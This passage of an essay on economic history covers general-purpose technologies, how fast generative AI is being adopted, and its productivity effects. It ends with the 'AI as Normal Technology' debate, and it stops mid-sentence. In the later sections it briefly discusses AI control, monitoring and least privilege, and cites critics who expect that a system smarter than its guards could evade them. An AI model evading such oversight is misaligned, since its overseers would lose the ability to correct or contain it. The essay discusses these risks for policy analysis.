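American industries also shared a change in the labour market. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers chose their workers more carefully and kept them longer. David and Wright believe that these new employment practices and the new factories reinforced each other, since an electrified plant depended more on steady, experienced people. Changes in organisation could also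 save a great deal by themselves. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes how Henry Ford took control of mines, shipping and railway freight in the early 1920s so that he could manage the flow of materials to his factories. In five years he cut the time it took to turn ore in the ground into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

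In a book review in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989, as businesses were filling their offices with computers.

David grouped the explanations into three kinds: statisticians might be failing to measure the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold the machines, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive. He preferred the third, but accepted that measurement accounted for part of the puzzle. Computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. He estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late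 1980s as electric power had spread through its factories by the start of the century.

He also found that offices were repeating the factory owners' habits. Many firms bought personal computers in addition to their large central machines, then used the PCs much of the time as simple terminals. Staff produced better-looking reports and spent hours learning each new version of the software, but their work was organised in much the same way as before.

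Growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming then rose from 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 per cent a year in 1996–2001. Crafts reproduces estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel in which the contribution of computers, software and telecommunications equipment to this growth rises from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole acceleration.

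On the same estimates, these technologies contributed 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, far more than steam did at its peak. American statisticians adjust computer prices for rising quality, which raises the figure, but only by a little under 0.2 points on Crafts's estimate. Crafts (2001) compared steam, electricity and computing by the same method in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* and concluded that the computer's contribution was relatively large even before 1995. Two years later he suggested that the real paradox might be why people had expected so much of computers.

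By about 2005 the boom had faded, and American productivity growth had fallen back towards its earlier pace. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) asks whether computers produced only ten years of gains. He thinks this disappointment deserves as much attention as electrification, as does the great boom after the Second World War, which came without radical new technologies. Like the electric motor, computers took a long time to raise productivity, but their gains were fairly brief, which someone who had studied only electrification would not expect.

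### Why the gains wait

A new technology usually needs complementary investment in skills, processes, buildings and organisation before it brings a return. Much of this investment never appears in a firm's accounts. When a factory buys a motor, statisticians record an investment, but they count the month its foremen spend working out where the machines should go as work that produced nothing.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J, as firms adopt a new technology. At first, firms put effort into producing know-how that nobody counts as output, so their productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the know-how helps them produce more measured output, but nobody has counted it as capital, so their productivity looks better than it is.

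Suppose a furniture maker employs 100 people who each make 10 cabinets a year, or 1,000 in all. It buys computer-controlled saws. In the first year it takes 20 people off production to redraw its designs, rearrange the workshop and train the others, so it makes 800 cabinets. In the second year it needs only 10 people for this and makes 900. In the third year everyone returns to production, and each person can now make 12.

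| Year | Cabinets | Measured output per worker | Corrected output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 800 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 12 | 11.4 |

The correction counts the reorganisation as something the firm produced for its own use. In the first two years it adds back the 200 and 100 cabinets that the diverted staff would otherwise have made. In the third year it subtracts a charge for using what they created, as it would for a machine worth 300 cabinets. If such a machine had to earn 20 per cent a year to cover wear and a return on the money, the charge would be 60 cabinets, leaving 1,140, or 11.4 per worker. Measured productivity rises by half between the first and third years, but the underlying improvement is 14 per cent. The firm gains 200 cabinets a year from the third year and recovers the 300 it gave up by the middle of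 the fourth.

However, the figures for the first two years would have looked the same if the new layout had been a failure. In that case the correction would have been wrong, because it assumes that the reorganisation was worth what it cost. We would expect productivity to fall before a delayed gain, but also when firms are wasting money, and David warned that some of the spending in such periods goes into approaches that don't work.

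Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used firms' stock market values to estimate how much unrecorded capital accompanied investment in computers and software. They concluded that by the end of 2017 American total factor productivity was about 16 per cent higher than the official figures implied. The method depends on investors valuing firms sensibly, which they don't always do.

Factory electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. Devine gives an index of American manufacturing output per unit of capital, which fell from 100 in 1879 to 48.9 in 1919 and recovered to 74.5 in 1929. That fall and recovery match the curve's shape, but the index had already dropped to 69.9 by 1899, when electric motors provided about a twentieth of factory power. Reorganisation around electricity can't have caused that part of the fall. It more convincingly explains the recovery, since in the 1920s output per unit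 of capital rose most where firms electrified most.

### Invention and wide use

If the gains depend on reorganisation, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that benefits most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains a lasting advantage over its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, which takes many competent engineers and technicians. He gives less weight to being first with an invention or leading the most prominent new industry.

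One of his cases is Japan's challenge to the United States. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. Ding argues that Japan fell short because American businesses put computers to good use in a wider range of industries than Japanese businesses did, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

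This is plausible, although Japan's share and property prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, and its banks were in trouble for years afterwards. Ding has only a few such contests to compare, so he cannot easily separate the effect of training from everything else that was happening.

The history of electricity partly supports him. According to David and Wright, Japan had electrified its factories more completely than the United States by 1930, using borrowed technology. Britain began late, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and had roughly caught up with America in factory electrification by the end of the decade. Followers could move quickly because they didn't have to repeat the pioneers' mistakes.

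But equal use of electricity did not bring equal gains. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that schooling explains some of the difference. American high schools had expanded in the preceding decades, and their graduates suited the new factories more because they could read, calculate and pick up new routines than because they had learned particular trades. A government that accepted this view would fund ordinary colleges and technical training, and would not judge its progress by how many frontier models its companies had built, or even by how many firms had bought access to them.

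### Does the category explain anything?

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, doubts that it is useful to group steam, electricity and computers together as "general-purpose technologies" (GPTs). In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), he argued that economists disagree about which inventions qualify and that the label adds little to what historians can say without it. His research on the 1930s supports this view. He found that American productivity grew strongly during the Depression because of advances in many separate fields, from chemicals to road transport.

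David and Wright find the concept useful but share some of this unease. Other economists' lists of general-purpose technologies include the waterwheel, railways, motor vehicles, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright suggest that there may not have been that many technological revolutions, and that some of the entries are really parts of others.

Economists also disagree about the evidence from electricity. David and Wright saw similar surges in productivity in the United States, Britain and Japan, and concluded that electrification had probably worked in much the same way in each. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in factories in those three countries and in France and Germany, and found no general boost to productivity from its spread. On their evidence, the American surge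 of the 1920s is a poor guide to what other countries should expect, and an even poorer guide to the effects of other technologies.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2016), in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that many such tests misunderstand the theory. They say only its early versions implied that these technologies must first slow growth and then speed it up. A general-purpose technology can renew growth without doing either. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it makes the concept less useful for prediction. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, officials cannot infer from that when its benefits will arrive.

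Policymakers would also find it hard to tell whether AI is a general-purpose technology. Two of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria are that many sectors use the technology and that it leads them to make inventions of their own, and people can confirm these only after the technology has spread. In 1899, when motors drove about a twentieth of factory machinery, an observer could have made a good case for electricity's future but could not have pointed to the redesigned factories of the 1920s. In the 1950s, enthusiasts made an equally confident case for nuclear power, which they expected to produce electricity too cheap to meter. It became an important source of electricity in some countries but did not transform a wide range of industries.

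Historians write about the delayed success of steam, electricity and computers because all three succeeded. Each had low use and disappointing results at first, but so did technologies that never caught on. Promoters of a failing product can therefore always cite electricity's slow start in its defense. To learn how often a slow start leads to large gains, historians would need to study the failures too, but most of the literature on general-purpose technologies starts with the ones that succeeded.

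Even among technologies that took hold, the cases are few and overlap. Computers run on electricity, and most of the evidence about both comes from the United States.

### How long the next delay will be

The three delays seem to get shorter each time, so someone could infer that the next might be shorter still. Crafts put the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years and the lag after the first commercial power stations at about 40. American productivity growth picked up after 1995, about 25 years after Intel's first microprocessor appeared in 1971.

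The pattern depends on the starting date one chooses. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of his paper, puts steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt, although both versions refer to the period after 1850. Starting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add nearly 60 years. Counting from ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, doubles the computer's delay and makes it longer than electricity's. The possible starting dates for AI are even further apart. A 25-year delay would have ended in 1981 if counted from the 1956 research workshop that gave the field its name. It would end in 2042 if counted from the publication of the transformer, and in 2047 if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

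The causes of the delays are better evidence than their lengths. Firms gained most from electricity, and probably from computers, after they reorganised their work, and they were slow to do so while their old equipment still worked. That gives good reason to expect similar delays wherever a hospital or a bank must change its procedures to use AI. It gives much less reason to expect a delay where a user can benefit without reorganising anything, such as a programmer who has a model write a script, or a criminal who has one look for flaws in other people's software. The productivity record covers only a technology's economic benefits, and harm can occur before those appear.

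David warned against using his comparison as a forecast. He offered it to show that it was too early to give up on computers, and he denied that it predicted a surge in productivity or how fast computers would spread. That would depend, he wrote, on private decisions and public policies not yet made. He was hopeful about computers, but he thought it foolish for governments to wait passively, because the gains depended on training and reorganisation that no market mechanism guaranteed.

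## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

David judged the spread of motors and computers by their share of the power or equipment that businesses used. AI has no equivalent figure. We could measure its spread by the number of people who have access to it, use it occasionally, or rely on it for hours a day, by the number of firms that have adopted it, or by the extra output it has produced. These measures differ so much that an enthusiast and a sceptic can both support their views with good data from the same month.

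### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared early use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, with early use of the personal computer (PC) and the internet. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. Government surveyors had asked workers in October 1984 whether they directly used a computer for their job, and Bick and colleagues asked nearly the same question about generative AI.

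Their respondents came from a commercial online panel, and people who answer surveys online may be unusually keen on chatbots. The economists weighted the answers to match the working-age population and compared them with other surveys. The Pew Research Center, which recruited people by post and included some without internet access, found that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The economists' online surveys later that year found 29 per cent, so the panel doesn't seem to have distorted the results much.

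Two years after ChatGPT's release, 26.5 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25 per cent of workers used a computer for their jobs. The gap was much wider outside work, where 34 per cent of adults used generative AI, compared with only 5 per cent who used a computer in 1984. Counting use both at work and outside it, generative AI had reached nearly 40 per cent of adults in two years. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 60 per cent after seven.

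The economists have since revised their 2024 figures upwards, and the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* describes work adoption as faster than the PC's, where the earlier draft had called it equally fast. Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Time Savings* run to May 2026, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* adds the August wave:

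| Survey | Adults who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job | Work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 2.1% |

The fall in AI use at work in August 2026 is larger than chance would usually produce, since each survey wave includes about 3,500 workers. But use at work also dipped between August and November 2024 and then rose for six consecutive quarters, so one decline is weak evidence that it has peaked.

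### Choosing the starting date

Bick and colleagues dated each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge in a footnote that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and that counting from that year would make PC adoption look slower.

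Choosing other dates can change the ranking. The table below uses the original survey results, in which 27 per cent of workers used generative AI in 2024 and 25 per cent used computers in 1984.

| AI counted from | Computers counted from | Years to 2024 | Years to 1984 | Faster at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | IBM PC, 1981 | 2 | 3 | About level |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Apple II, 1977 | 2 | 7 | AI |
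| Transformer, 2017 | IBM PC, 1981 | 7 | 3 | Computers |
| Transformer, 2017 | Intel microprocessor, 1971 | 7 | 13 | AI |

AI has spread at least as fast as computers if we count from a product launch for both, or from an invention for both. Computers come out ahead only if we count from a product launch for them and from a research paper for AI. The 1984 question also favoured the PC because it asked about computers in general, so a bank clerk would have answered yes even if she used a terminal connected to a mainframe installed years before the IBM PC existed.

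By 2026 the choice of starting date mattered less. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. That implies the PC took ten or eleven years, counted from 1981, so AI would be slightly ahead even if we counted from the transformer's introduction in 2017.

The comparison with the internet still depends on the starting date chosen for AI. Adoption of generative AI passed 60 per cent of adults about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, half the time the internet took. If the count starts with the transformer, AI took nearly nine years, longer than the internet. I would not put much weight on the second comparison, because the public could not use a transformer in 2017, whereas anyone with a modem could go online in 1995.

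### Users, revenue and hours

The figures reported by the companies themselves have grown fastest. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024, and in October 2025 Altman said it had more than 800 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its current sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios cited unnamed sources for a further rise in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

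Time spent using generative AI is a better measure of how much people depend on it than user counts or revenue. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe, and revenue can rise sharply because a few software firms run AI agents all day. In August 2026, generative AI assisted 5.3 per cent of American work hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. That average includes people who never use it. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that the share had been 6.3 per cent in the second quarter.

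These are workers' own estimates. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, examined 443 million hours of work at 1,111 organisations. Exame reports that 57 per cent of the AI users in ActivTrak's data spent less than 1 per cent of their hours in AI tools. The company's customers are not typical employers, but its data don't depend on workers' memories.

Frequent use has nevertheless grown quickly. In August 2025, 23 per cent of American employees used AI at least a few times a week and 10 per cent used it daily, according to the Gallup results in beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, Gallup's figures were 32 and 16 per cent. This increase is another reason for caution about the fall that Bick and colleagues recorded the same month.

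The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of individual tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. Use ranged from 87 per cent of computer research scientists to 5 per cent of animal caretakers. Among medical secretaries it was 17 per cent, though a common method of predicting AI use from job tasks had put the figure at 61 per cent. Bick and his co-authors think that privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in such jobs. If so, a better model alone would not raise use to the predicted level.

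### Why surveys of firms disagree

Firms appear to be adopting AI more slowly than their employees. At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms used it, according to the Census Bureau, compared with about 41 per cent of workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). By July 2026, the share of firms had reached 22 per cent on the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

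Part of the gap comes from counting a café and a car maker as one firm each. Employees can also start using a chatbot without telling anyone. Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, saw something similar in the early 2010s. Office workers frustrated with their employers' document systems signed up for Box through a web browser, and managers sometimes didn't find out for years.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that 11 per cent of firms, weighted by number of employees, used AI, and that use had fallen at large companies. The Census Bureau was then asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. It changed its method soon afterwards, so in the rise from 11 to 18 and later to 22 per cent, only the step from 18 to 22 measures growth.

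Even surveys of workers give different results. A Federal Reserve survey of households in October 2025 found that only one worker in four used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States leads Europe in surveys of workers but trails it in surveys of firms. Politicians in either place can therefore probably find a survey to support a claim that their country is falling behind.

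Executives report the widest adoption. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Forty-four per cent were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Only 37 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Small firms show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme used AI, but 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably more ambitious than most.

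### More code, few more releases

Software development can show why wide use of AI may produce modest results, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared their activity before and after adoption.

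The economists measured coding activity by commits, batches of changes a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. But developers started only about 50 per cent more projects and made about 30 per cent more releases, MIT Sloan reports. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

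Suppose a team writes 10 software changes a week and can review and test 13. If AI increases the number it writes by 180 per cent, to 28, the team can still release only 13. Releases rise by 30 per cent, and the backlog grows by 15 changes a week. Doubling the writing speed from there would make the backlog grow faster without increasing releases.

Real teams have some flexibility, because clearer code can make review quicker. Economists measure such flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort. A standard formula with this elasticity is

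output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done with AI, H is the remaining human work, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. If A rises without limit, output still rises by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are my assumption, and other weights would move the ceiling, but some ceiling remains as long as H stays fixed.

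*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at one company whose managers had told them to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the shared code. The AI-written requests were larger than the others, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41. The study found that, after allowing for size, they took about 20 per cent longer than the others to get from a first human review to acceptance.

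The company kept up by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Whether this was wise depends on how many faults the automated reviewer misses, since the company will have to repair those later. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

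Gains across the profession look smaller still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined 30 million commits with a program that recognises AI-written code. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of American functions in the programming language Python, and that the gain in output was 3.6 per cent. The gain is far below 180 per cent partly because it is an average across developers who used AI heavily, lightly or not at all.

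Checking takes up time in other jobs too. In a European Central Bank survey in June 2026, about 56 per cent of people who used AI at work said they got more done with it. Among those who didn't, the most common reason was the time spent checking or correcting its answers, according to InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026).

### The productivity statistics

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The yearly figure is the better guide because quarterly figures are volatile. Growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

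AI cannot have caused all of this improvement, since nearly half of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* (October 2025) reported that Goldman Sachs found the pickup concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting, which have good uses for AI, but thought it premature to give AI all the credit. Spending on AI is also different from benefiting from its use, since building a data centre adds to output during construction even if the models it runs turn out to be useless. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) attributed an earlier strong quarter to the AI spending boom.

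A study by the St. Louis Fed links the productivity gains more directly to AI use. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that industries where workers saved one percentage point more of their time with AI had productivity growth 2.7 points further above its earlier trend. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time saved account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The 2.7 points also look too large for AI alone to explain, because saving 1 per cent of working time should raise output per hour by about 1 per cent. Industries that were already improving quickly may have been quicker to take up AI, and the Fed's economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the faster growth.

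We can roughly estimate AI's effect on productivity from the time workers say it saves them. Bick and colleagues calculated in their first paper that saving 1.4 per cent of work hours could raise productivity by 1.1 per cent. At the same ratio, the 2.1 per cent saved in August 2026 would raise productivity by about 1.7 per cent, or a little over 0.4 per cent for each year since ChatGPT's release. That is slightly above Crafts's estimate for steam at its peak and well below the figure he reports for computers and related equipment before 1990.

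This estimate is probably too high, because workers may overstate the time they save or not use it for work. Executives see a smaller benefit. In an international survey of nearly 9,000 of them, 78 per cent said their firms used AI, but on average they thought it had added only about 0.2 per cent a year to productivity over three years (24 часа, *Парадоксът на 2026*, 2026). *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) summarises an earlier round of the survey, in which executives expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Small gains now and large ones later would fit the J-curve, but executives may also be repeatedly expecting gains that don't arrive.

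### A technology that arrives over existing wires

Electricity companies had to build power stations and run cables to every customer, who then had to wire the building and buy something to plug in. ChatGPT reached people who already owned a phone or laptop and paid for a connection. It was free to try and required no training. Bick and colleagues think this helps explain why generative AI spread so much faster outside work than the PC did. It is also the best reason to expect AI to keep reaching new users faster than electricity did.

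Existing networks also let AI improve faster. A factory that bought a motor in 1905 might have kept it for twenty years, but an AI company can replace the model behind a chat window with a better one overnight. AI still needs new infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31 per cent of American GDP, according to TechInformed. A shortage of chips or power could still limit heavy use. But new users don't have to wait for a data centre in their town, the way householders in 1900 had to wait for a power station.

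The low cost of trying AI also makes its popularity weaker evidence of its value. An employer who spent well over a thousand dollars on a PC in 1984 presumably expected it to be quite useful, while an employee who tries a free chatbot risks only a few minutes. Bick and colleagues warn that similar rates of adoption at work need not mean similar benefits.

AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies more closely after people start using it. Younger, better-educated and better-paid workers took it up first, as they did the PC, although men adopted AI sooner than women, while the reverse was true of computers, which spread early among secretaries. Most firms have been slow to profit from AI, and software companies that use it to produce far more code have had to change how they check that code. Factories similarly had to redesign their buildings to make good use of electric motors. Motors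 could not help with that work, but AI can do some of the reviewing that delays its own output, so firms could profit sooner this time, provided that people can trust its reviews.

Governments should choose their measure based on what concerns them. A treasury that hopes for higher tax revenue needs to watch productivity and profits, and has little reason yet to budget for a boom. Access to AI is the better measure for fraud or cyberattacks, because these can do harm before productivity rises.

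## What does "AI as normal technology" ask of policy, and what do its critics say?

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They based a programme for governing AI on the slow spread of earlier technologies. They called AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such a technology can transform society, but it spreads gradually and people keep control of it. They were answering optimists and pessimists who treat AI as something like a new species that may become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person.

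"AI as normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They present this future as the median outcome but give no probability for it. They conclude that governments should treat AI the way they treat other powerful technologies, and can control it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their view does not depend on Mueller's claim that AI is simply computing.

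Some readers took "normal" to mean dull or predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that powerful technologies usually surprise people. They noted that few observers foresaw the mental health problems that flattering chatbots would cause some users, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Because they find AI's social effects so hard to predict, they want governments to get better at reacting to them.

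### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and organisations decide to use a product and learn how.
4. **Diffusion:** working practices, institutions and laws change to suit it.

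After an AI company releases a better model, a law firm still needs a research tool that uses it, lawyers who know when to distrust the tool, and perhaps a new way of charging clients. A better model does little to speed up the change in billing. Organizations can be slow to change even when the drawbacks of waiting are obvious, as with air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck, as software teams learned when they wrote more code than they could review.

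*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. It describes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and says most of them relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes and disputes this passage. One more ambitious tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. The need for safety also slowed self-driving cars. They improve with practice, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but their developers could not let them crash thousands of times, so the process took more than two decades.

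Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. They reply that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, when the least cautious determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to adopt a sepsis tool while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

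In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that gives a different impression. Most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sensible, because an unreliable adviser can still catch errors and doctors remain liable for malpractice. The two surveys almost certainly asked different questions, so neither can settle how deeply doctors rely on AI. The AI Futures team adds that hours of use are a poor measure of influence, since an official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single sitting.

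The AI Futures critics' more important objection concerns who adopts AI. In their scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the barriers that hold back a hospital, because they have little regulation to satisfy and know how to use the product. The critics expect AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in a theory about how governments should treat AI.

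"AI as Normal Technology" does answer the point about recursive self-improvement. It argues that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the system, such as the time it takes to run a drug trial or test an economic policy. The AI Futures critics think some of these limits will give way. They point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and argue that the decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from practice. This argument works better for cars than for medicine. A more efficient researcher might need fewer patients in a trial, but would still have to wait to see whether they recovered. AI research needs computing power but seldom requires that kind of wait, so the outside limits are probably weakest where the AI Futures critics expect the fastest progress.

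### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They say people have gained power mainly by mastering tools, and that better AI is another tool that can make people more powerful.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In the paper's view, chance limits how well anyone can do either task, and the best humans are already close to that limit.

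The AI Futures team sees no reason to put the limit on forecasting there. Someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Later the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who outperformed them, and teams with statistical tools did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a fixed limit. They said that better polls improve forecasts and AI may too, but that human teams can use both. That reply makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that copied an AI's forecast would always tie with it. The original wording, which allowed the humans only simple tools, gives a fairer test.

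Because it treats AI as a tool, "AI as Normal Technology" also argues that people can control it without perfect alignment. Alignment means training an AI system to behave as people want, and control means limiting the damage it can do if it doesn't. An auditor can test a system before release, and a monitor can watch it in use and call in a person when something looks wrong. Under the security principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that books business trips might be able to read a calendar and spend up to £500, but not open the payroll.

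Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is valuable but cannot prevent misuse. A bank employee and a fraudster could both have a model write a polite email asking a customer to confirm an account number, and the prompt wouldn't show which of them sent it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into email filters, safer browsers and training for the people who receive such messages. They wrote in September 2025 that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard.

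The AI Futures authors agree that control will be valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but they doubt it would hold against a system that was smarter than its guards and wanted to evade them. An intelligence service spends a great deal on making sure its staff are loyal because, unlike a company using a spam filter, it has to consider that they might deliberately work against it.

Critics also doubt that companies will be as careful as the thesis requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they think a system that took orders too literally would fail those early tests. But in July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which its makers had told to avoid political correctness, called itself "MechaHitler" on a major social network. Its makers took it down briefly, and many people went back to asking it factual questions.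 The safeguards failed without any superior intelligence on Grok's part, evidently because its makers hadn't tested the change well enough. Least privilege depends on the same restraint, and companies have a reason to give an agent more access because that usually makes it more useful.

### Resilience and reducing uncertainty

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan summarized the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." In their essay, he and Kapoor also recommend reducing uncertainty through more research, transparency requirements for companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

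They distrust the usual way of dealing with uncertainty, which is to estimate probabilities. On that approach, a government should adopt a measure if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe that the measure would prevent, L is the loss and C is the measure's cost. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI models costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1,000 billion. It is worth having if p is above 1 per cent. An official who puts p at 0.1 per cent expects it to save $1 billion and rejects it, while one who puts p at 10 per cent expects it to save $100 billion and accepts it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates for AI often differ by this much or more. They rest on personal judgement, because forecasters have no record of similar events, such as an insurer has for car crashes, and no exact model, such as a poker player has.

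Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures that build it often bring ordinary benefits as well, which we can call B, so the test becomes

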